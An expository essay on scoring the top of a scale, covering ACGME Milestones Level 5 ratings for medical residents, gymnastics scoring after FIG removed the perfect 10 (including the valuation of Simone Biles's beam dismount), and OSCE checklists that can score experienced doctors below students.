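The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residency programmes in the United States and requires them to rate every resident twice a year against the Milestones, written descriptions of how a doctor's skills develop during training. ACGME expects few residents to reach the highest level.

### Five levels and a target

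Each specialty divides its work into subcompetencies, such as emergency stabilization or patient-centred communication, and describes five levels of performance for each. Ratings run from 1 to 5 in half-levels. *The Milestones Guidebook* (Edgar, McLean and colleagues, 2020) traces the five levels to the Dreyfus model of expertise, in which a learner moves from novice to expert. In 2011, ACGME decided to make Level 4 the graduation target and reserve Level 5 for aspirational performance.

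*The Thoracic Surgery Milestone Project* (2014) defines the levels in general terms. A resident at Level 4 substantially demonstrates the abilities targeted for graduates. Level 5 is a higher standard that "might describe the performance of someone who has been in practice for several years", and only "a few exceptional residents" should reach it. To receive a level, a resident must also substantially demonstrate the levels below it. Level 4 is a target, not a requirement, so the programme director can let a resident graduate without reaching it.

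### What Level 5 asks for

The Level 5 descriptions for particular subcompetencies don't always fit the general definition, which suggests that Level 5 is the same skill after a few more years of practice. Here are two condensed descriptions from the original emergency medicine Milestones.

| Subcompetency | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Focused history and physical examination | Brings together the essential data for managing the patient, from every available source | Identifies obscure or rare conditions from the history and examination alone |
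| Emergency stabilization | Recognizes promptly when further treatment is futile, and draws on other hospital services in difficult cases | Develops policies and protocols for managing or transferring critically ill patients |

In the first row, Level 5 is a harder version of Level 4, because the doctor reaches a more difficult diagnosis with less information. In the second row, Level 5 requires a different activity, writing a protocol. A doctor who has never written one stays at Level 4 or 4.5, even if she is the best resuscitator in the hospital. The ceiling for clinical skill in stabilization is therefore still close to the graduation target.

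More recent guidance for residents from UConn Health (2026) is closer to the second kind, describing a Level 5 resident as one who is "acting as a role model or coach for others". There is a reasonable case for this, since experienced doctors do teach and write protocols, and a committee can check whether a protocol exists much more easily than it can judge whether one excellent resuscitation was better than another. But a resident's chance to teach or write policy depends partly on what her programme offers, so a Level 5 of this kind partly measures opportunity.

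### How a committee arrives at a rating

For each subcompetency, a clinical competency committee picks the level that best describes the resident. ACGME, quoted by Ekpenyong, Padmore and Hauer, defines the committee as three or more active teaching faculty who review every resident's progress and advise the programme director. Members typically have supervisors' evaluation forms, test scores and written comments. Edgar and colleagues tell them to judge residents against the text of the Milestones, not against their peers.

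Committees may not work that way. For *ACGME Milestones in the Real World* (2022), researchers interviewed eight members of four committees within a week of a meeting. None had received formal training for the role. All began by assuming what level a typical resident should have reached at that point in training. They then compared the resident's average score on the supervisors' forms with the average for her peers and moved the rating up or down. When they had no data on a subcompetency, they assumed the resident was average and gave her the expected level.

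Eight people are a small sample, and the researchers recruited them through programme directors they knew. All four committees also ran transitional-year programmes, a single year of broad training for which *The Transitional Year Milestone Project* (2014) sets the target at Level 3. But if other committees work in the same way, the description of Level 5 has little influence on who receives it. A resident reaches it by being far enough ahead of her colleagues, so in a very strong group she may not reach it at all. Averaging the forms also hides the rare times she did something remarkable. The members found written comments about specific behaviour useful for telling residents apart, but got few of them for some subcompetencies.

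### How many graduates reach the target

The national figures in two ACGME reports do not show what share of residents reach Level 5, so they cannot confirm that it is as rare as ACGME intended. *Milestones PPV Report 2025* (Yamazaki, Sangha and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a resident with a given rating will finish below Level 4. In its worked example, a patient-care subcompetency in a three-year specialty, about 8.8% of all residents finish below Level 4 and roughly 91% finish at Level 4 or higher, but the example does not separate residents at Level 4 from those at Level 5. ACGME's annual report, *Milestones Report 2024* (Sangha, Kondur and colleagues, 2024), summarizes ratings from more than 162,000 residents and fellows in box plots, which show the median and the spread but not the share at each level.

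In *Emergency Medicine Milestones Final Ratings Are Often Subpar*, Gorgas, Joldersma and colleagues (2024) analysed the spring 2022 ratings of 2,637 final-year emergency medicine residents in 279 programmes. They counted 3.5 as on target because the ratings came in some weeks before graduation, and they assumed the resident would reach 4 by then. Even so, only 61.2% were on target in all 22 subcompetencies. Another 9.5% fell short in more than half of them, and 4.0% in every one.

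That last group, 105 residents, is oddly large, since only 15 residents missed 21 of the 22 targets and 14 missed 20. If committees had judged each target separately, the number of residents would probably not jump sevenfold between 21 missed targets and 22. More likely, some committees gave a resident the same low rating for everything.

The researchers also cite average ratings that suggest a committee's expectations influence its ratings. Emergency medicine residencies last three or four years. Third-year residents averaged 3.51 in the three-year programmes and 3.07 in the four-year ones, although both groups had spent the same time in training. Shorter programmes may teach faster, but committees may also give higher ratings to residents who are about to graduate. Fourth-year residents averaged 3.67, still below the target, so most final-year ratings were some way below the top of the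 scale.

### When raters cannot see the levels

Dehon, Jones and colleagues, in *Use of Emergency Medicine Milestones as Items on End-of-Shift Evaluations*, came close to testing how faculty would use the Level 5 descriptions if they did not know that these were meant for a few residents. At the University of Mississippi in 2013, they put 87 Milestones, word for word, on forms that supervisors filled in after a shift. Each form had nine or ten items, and supervisors answered yes or no to each, or skipped it if they had not seen the behaviour. The forms did not show which level an item came from. Items for first- and second-year residents came from Levels 1 to 3, and those for third- and fourth-year residents came from Levels 3 to 5.

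Over four months, 19 supervisors completed 763 forms on 33 residents and answered yes to 92% of the items they rated. On average, third-year residents received a yes on 78% of their Level 5 items, and fourth-year residents on 92%. The programme's committee, which used the forms along with other evidence, gave third-year residents an average level of 3.01 and fourth-year residents an average of 4.00.

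The supervisors were lenient about everything, so the result does not show that the Level 5 descriptions in particular are too easy. Scores on Level 3 items did not differ significantly between first-year and fourth-year residents either. Some supervisors said they "felt bad" about answering no. Residents could see who had rated them and often asked for an explanation. They sent out the forms themselves, so they could avoid having a bad shift evaluated. When the researchers counted every skipped item as a no, the Level 5 figures were still 69% and 89%. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no items with global ratings and training the supervisors extensively.

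The study's title calls the forms' results overestimates, and a yes rate of 78% is hard to defend for a standard that few should reach. But the committee's ratings are a doubtful benchmark. Its averages for the four years of training were 1.02, 1.91, 3.01 and 4.00, almost exactly the number of the year. The standard deviations in the first and fourth years were only 0.04 and 0.06, so residents within each of those years had nearly identical averages. Dehon and colleagues acknowledge that knowing each resident's year may have biased the committee. An exceptional resident would have been hard to find in either set of results, because the forms credited nearly everyone with expert behaviour and the committee may have recorded little more than seniority.

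### Identical ratings and lenient programmes

Committees also often give a resident the same level in every subcompetency, which ACGME calls straight-lining. Sangha and colleagues report how common this was in the 2023–24 academic year.

| Specialty | First-year residents | Final-year residents |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic radiology | 36.0% | 43.8% |
| Surgery | 26.9% | 33.1% |
| Internal medicine | 15.4% | 23.5% |
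| Emergency medicine (three-year) | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Pediatrics | 4.1% | 8.4% |

Some of these strings may be accurate. As Sangha and colleagues point out, a graduating resident can be at Level 4 in everything, but this is unlikely to be true of so many residents. If a committee judged 22 subcompetencies independently, and each had an 80% chance of matching the resident's usual level, all 22 would match less than 1% of the time. For all 22 to match 22% of the time, each would need a chance of about 93%. Residents' abilities tend to be correlated, which makes matches more common than this calculation suggests. But pediatrics also has 22 subcompetencies, and its rate is well under half that of emergency medicine, so committees' habits probably explain part of the difference.

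Straight-lining defeats one purpose of a reserved top level. A resident who is outstanding at one thing and sound at the rest should get one 5 and otherwise 4s. If the committee gives her all 4s, her ratings don't show where she is outstanding. In all five specialties, identical ratings are more common in the final year than in the first, which would make sense if some committees treat the graduation target as the natural place to stop.

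A rating also depends on where the resident trains. Hamstra and Yamazaki (2025), in *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings*, plotted medical knowledge ratings in obstetrics and gynecology by programme. Most programmes had similar averages, but the highest and lowest differed so much that a strong resident in a low-rating programme could look worse than residents elsewhere. They compared each programme's average rating with its residents' average score on the specialty's certification examination. Some programmes had good examination scores and low ratings, and others had the reverse, so differences in knowledge are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The article does not estimate how much of the variation in ratings is due to the programme.

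Hamstra and Yamazaki recommend that researchers compare each resident with her own programme's average. A resident with a 4.0 where the average is 3.4 is 0.6 ahead, while a resident with a 4.5 where the average is 4.4 is only 0.1 ahead. This corrects for lenient committees, but it also penalizes residents whose colleagues really are excellent. Hamstra and Yamazaki also suggest that committees keep as closely as possible to the wording of the Milestones.

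The ratings still have some value. Yamazaki and colleagues cite studies that link them to certification scores, patient complaints and surgical performance early in a doctor's career. Those links support the scale as a whole, but they could hold even if committees used Level 5 badly, because most of the differences between residents are at lower levels.

### Whether a described top level works

A described top level leaves room above the target and shows a good resident what she could work on next, which is a clear advantage over a single pass mark or a quota. ACGME's *Purpose of a Clinical Competency Committee* (2020) asks committees to identify residents who exceed expectations and offer them further opportunities, and a Level 5 rating could help with that. It also matters that nobody needs a Level 5 to graduate. If employers or fellowship programmes began selecting on Level 5 ratings,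 as residency programmes did on Step 1 scores, committees would come under pressure to award more of them.

The weakness is that ACGME must decide in advance what excellence looks like. If the Level 5 text mentions only protocols, a resident earns nothing for being unusually good at keeping a frightened team calm, just as an essay earns nothing for originality under a rubric that doesn't score it. Edgar and colleagues acknowledge that the Milestones cover only the core of a discipline. ACGME could loosen the wording so that any exceptional performance counts, but committees would then have to recognize it with little guidance from the text.

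Committees would also have little practice in recognising a resident who deserves a 5. The programmes that Gorgas and colleagues studied averaged about nine final-year residents. If one in twenty deserved a 5 in a given subcompetency, a committee would see one about every two years, and some of its members would have left before the next.

Ratings that committees seldom use may be unreliable, as the bottom of the scale shows. In the worked example from Yamazaki and colleagues, residents rated 2.0 or lower halfway through their final year had a 72.4% chance of finishing below Level 4. For those rated 1.0 or lower, the figure was only 12.1%. The weakest residents are unlikely to have had the best chance of reaching Level 4, so many of the ratings of 1.0 or lower were probably mistakes or came from committees that used the scale in an unusual way.

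More training would help, but committees need examples to train on. One in twenty of the emergency medicine residents in the 2022 data would be about 130 people nationwide. If programmes shared detailed accounts of what some of them did, a committee would read about more Level 5 performances in a year than it is likely to see itself in a decade.

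## Gymnastics after 2006: a score with no maximum

ACGME has to describe excellent work before it has seen much of it. The International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) has a similar problem. Its rulebook, the Code of Points, lists the skills that earn credit, but the best gymnasts keep inventing harder ones. In 2006 FIG abolished the maximum score so that a harder routine could score more than an easier one performed equally well. Its officials still have to decide what each new skill is worth.

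### Why a score out of 10 stopped working

At the 1976 Olympics, the Romanian gymnast Nadia Comăneci received seven scores of 10.0. Her compatriot Daniela Silivaş also received seven at the 1988 Games, with much harder routines. The scores don't show how much the sport had advanced, because Comăneci had already reached the top of the scale.

By 2004 the rules gave credit for difficulty, but only up to a maximum start value of 10.0. According to USA Gymnastics' *Women's Artistic Scoring*, a routine's start value was the score it would receive if the gymnast made no mistakes. A woman's routine began at 8.8 if it met the basic requirements, and it earned bonuses for hard skills and connections between skills. Judges then deducted points for faults.

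The American gymnast Carly Patterson lost part of her bonus this way in the 2004 Olympic balance beam final. Her skills and connections added 1.4 to the 8.8, for a total of 10.2, which the rules cut to 10.0. She scored 9.775 after deductions. The extra 0.2 gave her some protection if the judges refused credit for one of her connections, but it could not put her ahead of a rival whose routine added up to exactly 10.0. Once a gymnast had that protection, adding another hard skill could not raise her score and could lead to more deductions.

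Two disputes at the same Games drew attention to the scoring. In the high bar final, spectators booed for several minutes at the score of Alexei Nemov, a Russian whose routine included six releases, skills in which a gymnast lets go of the bar and catches it again. The judges raised his score slightly, but he did not win a medal. Any release beyond those he needed for a start value of 10.0 did not add to his score.

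The other dispute was about a judging mistake in the men's all-around final, which adds up scores from all the apparatus. Judges gave Yang Tae-young of South Korea a start value of 9.9 on the parallel bars when it should have been 10.0. He finished third, 0.049 points behind the American winner, Paul Hamm, so adding the missing tenth would have put him first. FIG suspended three judges but did not change the result, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected Yang's appeal.

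Removing the maximum would not have prevented that mistake, since officials would still have had to add up the value of his routine. A clear way to challenge the total might have helped more. FIG's *Code of Points* (2006) for women's gymnastics allowed a coach to query the content score as soon as it appeared, for $300 the first time, and required officials to decide by the end of the rotation. USA Gymnastics notes that the earlier procedure was similar but not written into the Code, and that officials used video review for the women but not for the men.

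### Adding difficulty to execution

FIG approved the new system at meetings in Baku in October 2005 and introduced it in January 2006. One panel of judges adds up points for what the routine contains, and another deducts points for how the gymnast performs it. FIG first called the results the A-score and the B-score, and later the difficulty score and the execution score. The table gives the women's rules for bars, beam and floor for 2009–2012. FIG has since changed some details but kept the two scores.

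| Part of the score | How a gymnast earns it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty: skills | Her eight hardest different skills, at 0.1 for an A, 0.2 for a B and so on | None fixed |
| Difficulty: requirements | Five required kinds of skill, at 0.5 each | 2.5 |
| Difficulty: connections | 0.1 or 0.2 for each qualifying combination | None fixed |
| Execution | Starts at 10.0 and loses deductions, from 0.1 for a small error to 1.0 for a fall | 10.0 |

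Six judges mark execution at major international events, and the gymnast receives the average of the middle four scores. On vault, where she performs a single skill at a time, each vault has its own difficulty value.

USA Gymnastics rescored Patterson's beam routine under these rules and got 5.8 for difficulty and about 9.6 for execution, a total of 15.4. The difficulty score includes only 2.0 of the 2.5 available for requirements, because her routine had no series of dance skills. She would presumably have added one if it had earned her points, and USA Gymnastics warns that nobody would build a routine this way under the new system.

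The change can reverse the ranking of two gymnasts. Suppose one scores 6.8 for difficulty and 7.9 for execution, for a total of 14.7. Her rival scores 5.6 for difficulty but 8.9 for execution, and loses by 0.2 with a total of 14.5.

The first gymnast would almost certainly have lost under the old cap. Patterson's routine, worth 5.8 in the new system, had reached the maximum start value with 0.2 to spare, so both these routines would probably have started at or near 10.0. With the same deductions, the harder one would have scored 7.9 and the easier 8.9. The old deductions were somewhat lighter, with only 0.5 for a fall, but even if her deductions included a fall, she would still have been about half a point behind.

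A margin of 0.2 is also small compared with the disagreement that FIG tolerates. Under the 2006 rules, the four execution marks that counted could differ by up to 0.6 on a routine with more than 2.0 in deductions before a supervisor had to intervene. Averaging the marks removes much of this error, but disagreement among the judges may still determine who wins a close contest.

The execution score still has a ceiling of 10.0, but elite gymnasts seldom get near it, so their scores do not cluster at the top. The criteria are a more important limit, because judges can only deduct for faults. Under the 2006 rules, judges made no deduction for a handstand on the bars within 10 degrees of vertical, so a gymnast who was exactly vertical got the same mark as one who was 9 degrees off. Judges also could not add anything for a flawless routine that was unusually expressive.

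The difficulty score has a limit, since only eight skills count and the table of skills always has a hardest entry. But no gymnast can fill a routine with eight of the hardest skills. FIG describes the table as "open ended" and can extend it when someone performs a harder skill.

### What a new skill is worth

A gymnast who wants to perform a skill not in the table has to ask FIG to rate it. In the 2006 Code, FIG encouraged coaches to submit new skills at any time of year, with technical drawings and a video. FIG's *2022–2024 Code of Points* sets a deadline of 24 hours before podium training, the official practice session in the competition arena. The women's technical committee chooses the skill's letter rating, and the gymnast has the right to receive the decision in writing within a reasonable time before the competition.

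Officials at other international competitions can also rate a new skill, but under the 2006 rules the value they gave it applied only at that event, and FIG could later change it. A skill entered the permanent table only after a gymnast had completed it at an official FIG competition, such as a World Championships. ABC11's *Simone Biles upset by official reaction to her newest signature move* explains that a gymnast must also perform a skill successfully to have it named after her.

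FIG adds skills throughout each four-year Olympic cycle. FIG (2026) lists the new women's skills of 2025, including one that China's Zhang Yihan performed on the uneven bars at a World Cup in Cottbus, and announces an updated Code that includes them. FIG's *Rules* page has a women's Code dated 13 March 2026, well before the current cycle ends in 2028. FIG can revise the whole table at the end of a cycle, including the values of old skills. Some AI developers now similarly revise rubrics during training.

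Because of these revisions, scores from different cycles are not comparable. The 2006 Code counted ten skills, and FIG's example in it was a routine with four C skills, four Ds and two Es, which together earned 3.8. When FIG reduced the number to eight, the two least valuable skills stopped counting, and the same routine would have earned 3.2. The new scale can separate gymnasts who compete under the same rules, but it can't easily be used to tell whether today's champions are better than those of 2006.

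### The Biles dismount

In 2019 Simone Biles, the reigning Olympic all-around champion, planned a new balance beam dismount with two backward somersaults and two twists. Officials at that year's US championships gave it a provisional value of I, or 0.9, according to Balance Beam Situation's *Double-Twisting Double Tuck (Biles)*. Before the World Championships in Stuttgart that October, FIG's committee rated it H, or 0.8. Biles responded on Twitter with an expletive, and USA Gymnastics said it "respectfully disagrees" (Euronews, 2019).

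According to Fox Sports' *Gymnastics body says risk affected Biles dismount grading*, H was already one letter above any other skill in the women's beam table, so FIG did extend the scale for her, but by the smallest possible step. Critics thought the step was too small because of how FIG had valued the same extra twist elsewhere, which Balance Beam Situation sets out.

| Apparatus | Double somersault with one twist | With two twists | Gain |
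|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven bars | D | F | 0.2 |
| Floor | E | H | 0.3 |
| Balance beam | G | H | 0.1 |

By analogy, the beam dismount should have been worth an I or a J. The comparison isn't conclusive, since an extra twist may not add the same difficulty on every apparatus, but if anything it should probably add more on the beam. A gymnast takes off for a floor skill from a run on a sprung surface, while the beam is 10 centimetres wide and allows a much shorter approach.

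FIG cited safety as well as difficulty in its defence. Its committee referred to the risk in landing double somersaults from the beam, "including a potential landing on the neck", and to many earlier decisions made to protect gymnasts. Popsugar reports that it also considers the technical direction of the sport when it assigns values. Good Morning America quotes FIG as saying that it had to think of the safety of gymnasts around the world and did not base its decisions purely on one gymnast.

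A low value discourages gymnasts who are likely to fall. Suppose a gymnast can already do the version with one twist, worth 0.7. A fall deducts 1.0, so the extra 0.1 for an H raises her expected score only if the second twist increases her chance of falling by less than 10 percentage points. The limit would be 20 points at I and 30 at J. A gymnast whose risk would rise from 5% to 20% would therefore gain on average from attempting the dismount if it were rated I, but lose if it were rated H. The calculation leaves out smaller faults and assumes that she lands feet first, but it explains why FIG expected the value to influence what others attempted.

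Critics of the decision used nearly the same reasoning. One, quoted in Good Morning America's *Is Simone Biles’ new beam dismount too risky for others?*, complained that nobody would try the dismount if it was rated H, but that a J would give gymnasts something to aim for. Dominique Dawes, a 1996 Olympic champion, sided with Biles and thought officials did not know how to handle a gymnast so far ahead of her time.

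FIG uses a skill's difficulty value for two purposes. Its 2022–2024 Code lists identifying the best gymnast and guiding the composition of routines among the aims of the rules. A value that accurately reflects difficulty helps with the first aim, and a value reduced for safety may help with the second. When FIG lowers a value to deter unprepared gymnasts from attempting a skill, gymnasts who can perform it safely lose part of the credit. This loss results from the officials' decision, because the scale has room for a higher value.

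Even a committee that cared only about difficulty would have struggled to assign the dismount a value. The Rasch model estimates a criterion's difficulty from who meets it and who doesn't, and a skill that one gymnast has performed a few times provides almost no such data. The committee has to use its judgement and compare the skill with familiar ones, which is why the floor and bars values mattered so much to Biles's supporters.

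### Whether difficulty crowds out everything else

The most common complaint about the 2006 system is that gymnasts now neglect execution and artistry in order to perform harder skills. The point values do give them a reason to. In a sample bars score from USA Gymnastics, the judges deduct 0.3 for artistry and 0.7 for other execution faults. A gymnast could recover the artistry deduction by making three of her skills one letter harder.

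Difficulty's effect on the rankings in a final depends on how widely the difficulty and execution scores vary. If the finalists' difficulty scores run from 5.6 to 6.8 and their execution scores are within 0.3 of each other, difficulty will mostly decide the medals, even though execution contributes more points to every total. Under the old cap, many finalists had the same start value, so execution decided nearly everything. That balance was partly a by-product of the maximum, so critics who claim that difficulty now counts for too much need to say what the right balance is.

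In the new system's first year, critics pointed to Vanessa Ferrari of Italy, who won the women's all-around title at the 2006 World Championships despite a fall from the beam. The deduction for a fall was then 0.8, which a gymnast could make up with enough extra difficulty. The same could happen under the old system. Hamm won his Olympic title in 2004 after falling on the landing of his vault, when the deduction was only 0.5. An all-around champion has the highest total over several apparatus, so a lead on the others can outweigh one bad mistake.

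FIG later increased the deduction for a fall and reduced how much a gymnast could gain from harder skills. In 2006, a gymnast who made each of her ten counting skills one letter harder gained 1.0, more than the 0.8 deducted for a fall. From 2009, only eight skills counted, so the same upgrade gained her 0.8, less than the 1.0 deducted for a fall. The higher deduction would probably not have changed the result in 2006, since Ferrari won by a little under 0.3 points and would have lost only another 0.2.

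The 2009–2012 rules required at least three of the eight skills that counted on beam and floor to be dance skills. The 2022–2024 Code has separate artistry sections for both apparatus and artistry checklists for judges. These rules let judges penalize poor presentation, but artistry is still part of a score that starts at 10.0 and can only fall. A gymnast can therefore gain less from exceptional artistry than from adding another twist.

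Defenders of the system reply that without credit for difficulty, a gymnast who attempts harder skills than her rivals risks losing marks and cannot gain any. USA Gymnastics adds that spectators can now see how a score came about, since the difficulty and execution marks are separate. They can tell whether the winner won through harder skills or cleaner ones. Many spectators still missed the perfect 10, and women's college gymnastics in the United States kept it.

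The objection about injuries is harder to assess. A system that always awards more points for harder skills gives gymnasts a reason to attempt dangerous ones, and FIG evidently believes they respond to this incentive. Fox Sports reports that FIG sometimes lowers the values of risky skills to make safer ones more attractive. In its statement on Biles, FIG also mentioned the handspring double front somersault, a vault whose value it had cut from 7.0 to 6.4 in 2017. A gymnast who under-rotates this vault can land on her head or neck. But gymnasts were inventing dangerous skills long before 2006, and a rise in injuries since then would not by itself show that the scoring was responsible, because training hours, equipment and the reporting of injuries have also changed.

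FIG also has ways to discourage reckless attempts without lowering the reward for a safe one. Its 2006 Code required an extra soft mat for dismounts and gave a zero for any vault in which the gymnast failed to land feet first or did a round-off onto the springboard without the protective collar. A penalty for a dangerous landing does not affect a gymnast who lands safely, so it would have left Biles with full credit for her dismount. However, judges can apply it only after someone has landed badly, and it may not deter a gymnast who overestimates her ability. A low value for the skill at least gives her a reason to leave it out.

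## Clinical checklists that score experts below students

Gymnasts earn more for harder skills, even if FIG sometimes awards less than a skill deserves. But in some objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), doctors can lose marks by working like experts. OSCE examiners often score candidates against a checklist of questions and actions.

### How an OSCE works

Candidates in an OSCE rotate through timed stations, performing a task at each, such as interviewing a patient or examining a joint. The patient is usually a standardized patient, someone trained to portray a case the same way for every candidate. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) describes a typical examination at a Saudi medical college, where fourth-year students had six minutes at each of ten stations. The examiner filled in a checklist while watching, then gave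 a global rating from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (excellent). Other examinations use only one of the two forms.

In the earliest OSCEs, medical faculty watched the candidates. In the mid-1980s some schools began putting a simulated patient at every station, and watching everyone became impractical. Petrusa (2004), in *Taking Standardized Patient-Based Examinations to the Next Level*, gives the example of an examination with 17 patients and 68 students, which would have required faculty to observe 1,156 encounters. Schools had the standardized patients fill in the checklists instead. A layperson can reliably record whether a student asked about weight loss, but nobody had trained the patients to judge whether the student's questions followed a sensible line of thought.

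According to Petrusa, average scores on these examinations are nearly always between 65% and 75%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points. Full marks are about four standard deviations above the average, so candidates rarely reach the top of the scale. If strong candidates score lower than they deserve, the checklist's content is probably the reason.

### The Hodges experiment

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 family physicians. Each interviewed two standardized patients for 15 minutes at psychiatry stations. Examiners gave each interview a checklist score and a global score made up of five 5-point ratings.

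The physicians had the highest global scores and the lowest checklist scores. The checklist placed practising doctors below students, whereas an ordinary ceiling effect would have made the three groups look alike. A year earlier, Hodges and his colleagues had compared residents with clerks on eight psychiatry stations. The residents received higher global ratings, but the two groups' checklist scores were similar.

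The 1999 experiment was small, and both its stations were from outside the physicians' specialty. The global ratings are the only evidence that the physicians interviewed better, and examiners may have guessed who was experienced from age or manner. The clerks may also have been better prepared for a checklist. Petrusa explains that medical schools teach students to take a complete history and grade them on whether they include every element. Physicians who have practiced for years have had no recent reason to rehearse that.

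### How a better doctor loses marks

The usual explanation is that experts need to ask fewer questions. Petrusa cites research from the early 1970s in which clinicians working in their own field thought of the correct diagnosis sooner than other competent doctors and needed less information to confirm it. He expected such experts to score lower than non-experts when the score was the percentage of listed actions they completed.

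The way schools write checklists adds to the problem. Chumley points out in *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* that experts differ greatly in what they ask a given patient, so a panel of experts tends to keep only the items everyone agrees on. Many of these are general questions that a student can ask without knowing anything about the disease, such as when the symptoms started or what medicines the patient takes.

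Suppose a station presents a 72-year-old woman with a new headache. She has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness unless treated promptly with steroids. The checklist has 20 items worth one mark each, and the pass mark is 12.

An experienced doctor asks a patient when her headache began, where it hurts, and whether her jaw hurts when she chews. When she says yes, the doctor asks about her scalp, vision, previous headaches and medicines, feels the arteries at her temples, explains the diagnosis and starts treatment. A student asks every standard question about pain and general health, then suggests a tension headache.

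| Checklist items | Marks available | Doctor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the headache | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Other general symptoms, including changes in vision | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Medical background | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Signs of an inflamed artery | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct diagnosis and urgent treatment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 15 |

The doctor fails and the student passes because the doctor loses ten marks for leaving out questions whose answers would probably not have changed the treatment, while the student loses only five for missing a disease that could blind the patient.

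*Performance Comparison of Junior Residents and ChatGPT* describes a checklist that scores clinical reasoning by the number of possible diagnoses a doctor names. It gives 3 points for three or more, 2 for two, and 1 for one or none. A doctor who names only the correct diagnosis gets the same score as one who names none.

Chumley also notes that two candidates can earn the same mark for different reasons. One student asks a patient with a headache about nausea and vision because she suspects migraine. Another asks because he puts those questions to every patient. A doctor watching them could tell the difference, but both students get the marks.

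In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), researchers coded every utterance in videotaped interviews, with the same group sizes and interview length as in the 1999 experiment. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. All groups averaged more than one utterance every ten seconds, or over 90 per interview. In a 90-utterance interview, a clerk would ask about 68 questions and a physician about 60.

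That is a smaller difference than the usual explanation suggests. The physicians still asked many questions, so their low checklist scores may have had as much to do with which questions they chose as with how many they asked. About a third of their utterances were not questions but included empathic comments, explanations and summaries, which get no credit on a checklist that only counts questions. Hodges and his colleagues wanted examiners to give credit for these, but only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups. They described the patterns of expertise as "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification", which suggests that adding more items may not solve the problem.

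### Evidence from other examinations

Many medical educators came to treat the Hodges result as a general rule. *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels* (Wood and Pugh, 2019) tested it on the examination that internal medicine residents at the University of Ottawa take every year. The study used results from 2014 to 2016. Each year, between 73 and 86 residents in their first to fourth years took nine new stations, and examiners filled in a checklist and a set of rating scales at every station.

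The rule held at one of the 27 stations, where ratings rose with each year of training and checklist scores did not. At 13 others, the two scores rose equally. Most of these were structured orals, in which residents talk through their approach to a problem. At communication stations, neither score distinguished residents by year of training.

Wood and Pugh suggest that checklists had improved since the 1990s. Theirs concentrated on the key features of each case, the few steps that matter most, rather than everything a candidate could ask. Their Ottawa stations were also harder, testing at the level of a fourth-year resident, whereas Hodges and his colleagues had used stations designed for clerks. Easy stations could explain why an older checklist failed to separate residents from clerks, just as easy questions fail to separate strong candidates in the Rasch model, but they could not by themselves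 explain why physicians scored below both groups.

The study has two weaknesses as a reply to Hodges. The same examiner completed both forms, so one who was impressed by a resident may have been generous with doubtful checklist items. All the candidates were residents, so the study did not cover the expert end of the range, where Hodges and his colleagues found the reversal. The results are good evidence that a modern checklist can track progress during training, but a doctor with twenty years of practice might still score below a fourth-year resident on it.

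A 2015 review by Ilgen and colleagues covered 45 studies that used both checklists and rating scales in simulation-based assessment. Wood and Pugh, citing the review, report that seven studies favoured rating scales, two favoured checklists, and 25 found no difference. These counts give little support to a general rule favouring either form. But a small study can easily miss a real difference, and the counts don't show how many studies included experienced doctors.

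Some studies did include experienced doctors and found no reversal. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound, median checklist scores were 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants. The consultants scored significantly higher than the residents. Chumley's account of checklists helps to explain why. She considers them ideal for procedures whose steps everyone should complete the same way each time, such as inserting an intravenous line. Scanning a heart is closer to this than interviewing a psychiatric patient is, because a scan is incomplete if even an expert skips a view of the heart.

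Even in a technical procedure, though, a checklist may compress differences at the top. *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation* compares novice and expert surgeons preparing blood vessels for breast reconstruction. The experts averaged 10.0 on the checklist and the novices 9.4, a gap of about half a standard deviation, compared with about one and a half standard deviations on a rating scale of technical skill. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison is only suggestive.

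Taken together, the studies make it unlikely that checklists generally score experts below students. The reversal is most plausible in interviews and diagnosis, where an expert can safely leave things out, and with long checklists that weight every question equally.

### Writing a better checklist

The obvious remedy is to remove the items that an expert can skip. On the headache station, an examiner might keep only eight: onset, previous headaches, vision, jaw pain, scalp tenderness, the arteries at the temples, diagnosis and treatment. The doctor would then score 8 out of 8 and the student 3, which puts them in the right order. But because the doctor now has full marks, a colleague who did all eight and also discovered that the patient was too frightened of steroids to take them would get the same score.

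Examiners can also keep a wider range of items and give more marks for the important ones. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe how the University of Leeds does this in its final-year examination. Some items cover a group of related actions, and examiners can mark them as inadequate, adequate or excellent. Exploring the strain on a patient's carer earns 0, 2 or 4 marks, while adequate hand hygiene earns 0 or 2.

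To find out how much the weights matter, the researchers rescored one year's results with every item worth a single mark and no credit for partial performance. The result changed for eight candidates (3%), of whom five passed only without the weights and three only with them. If borderline candidates make up about a tenth of the year group, as the researchers assume, roughly 30% of them were affected. The examination's reliability hardly changed, from 0.69 with the weights to 0.68 without them.

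Homer and colleagues argue that the weighted results are more valid because clinicians chose the weights. That is reasonable, but the study had no separate measure of competence, so it could not establish which eight decisions were right. It also included only students, so it could not test whether weighting stops experts from scoring below them. That depends on how the weights are set. On the headache station, giving 4 marks to each of the last five items would put the doctor ahead of the student by 25 to 15, while giving 2 marks to each would leave both on 15.

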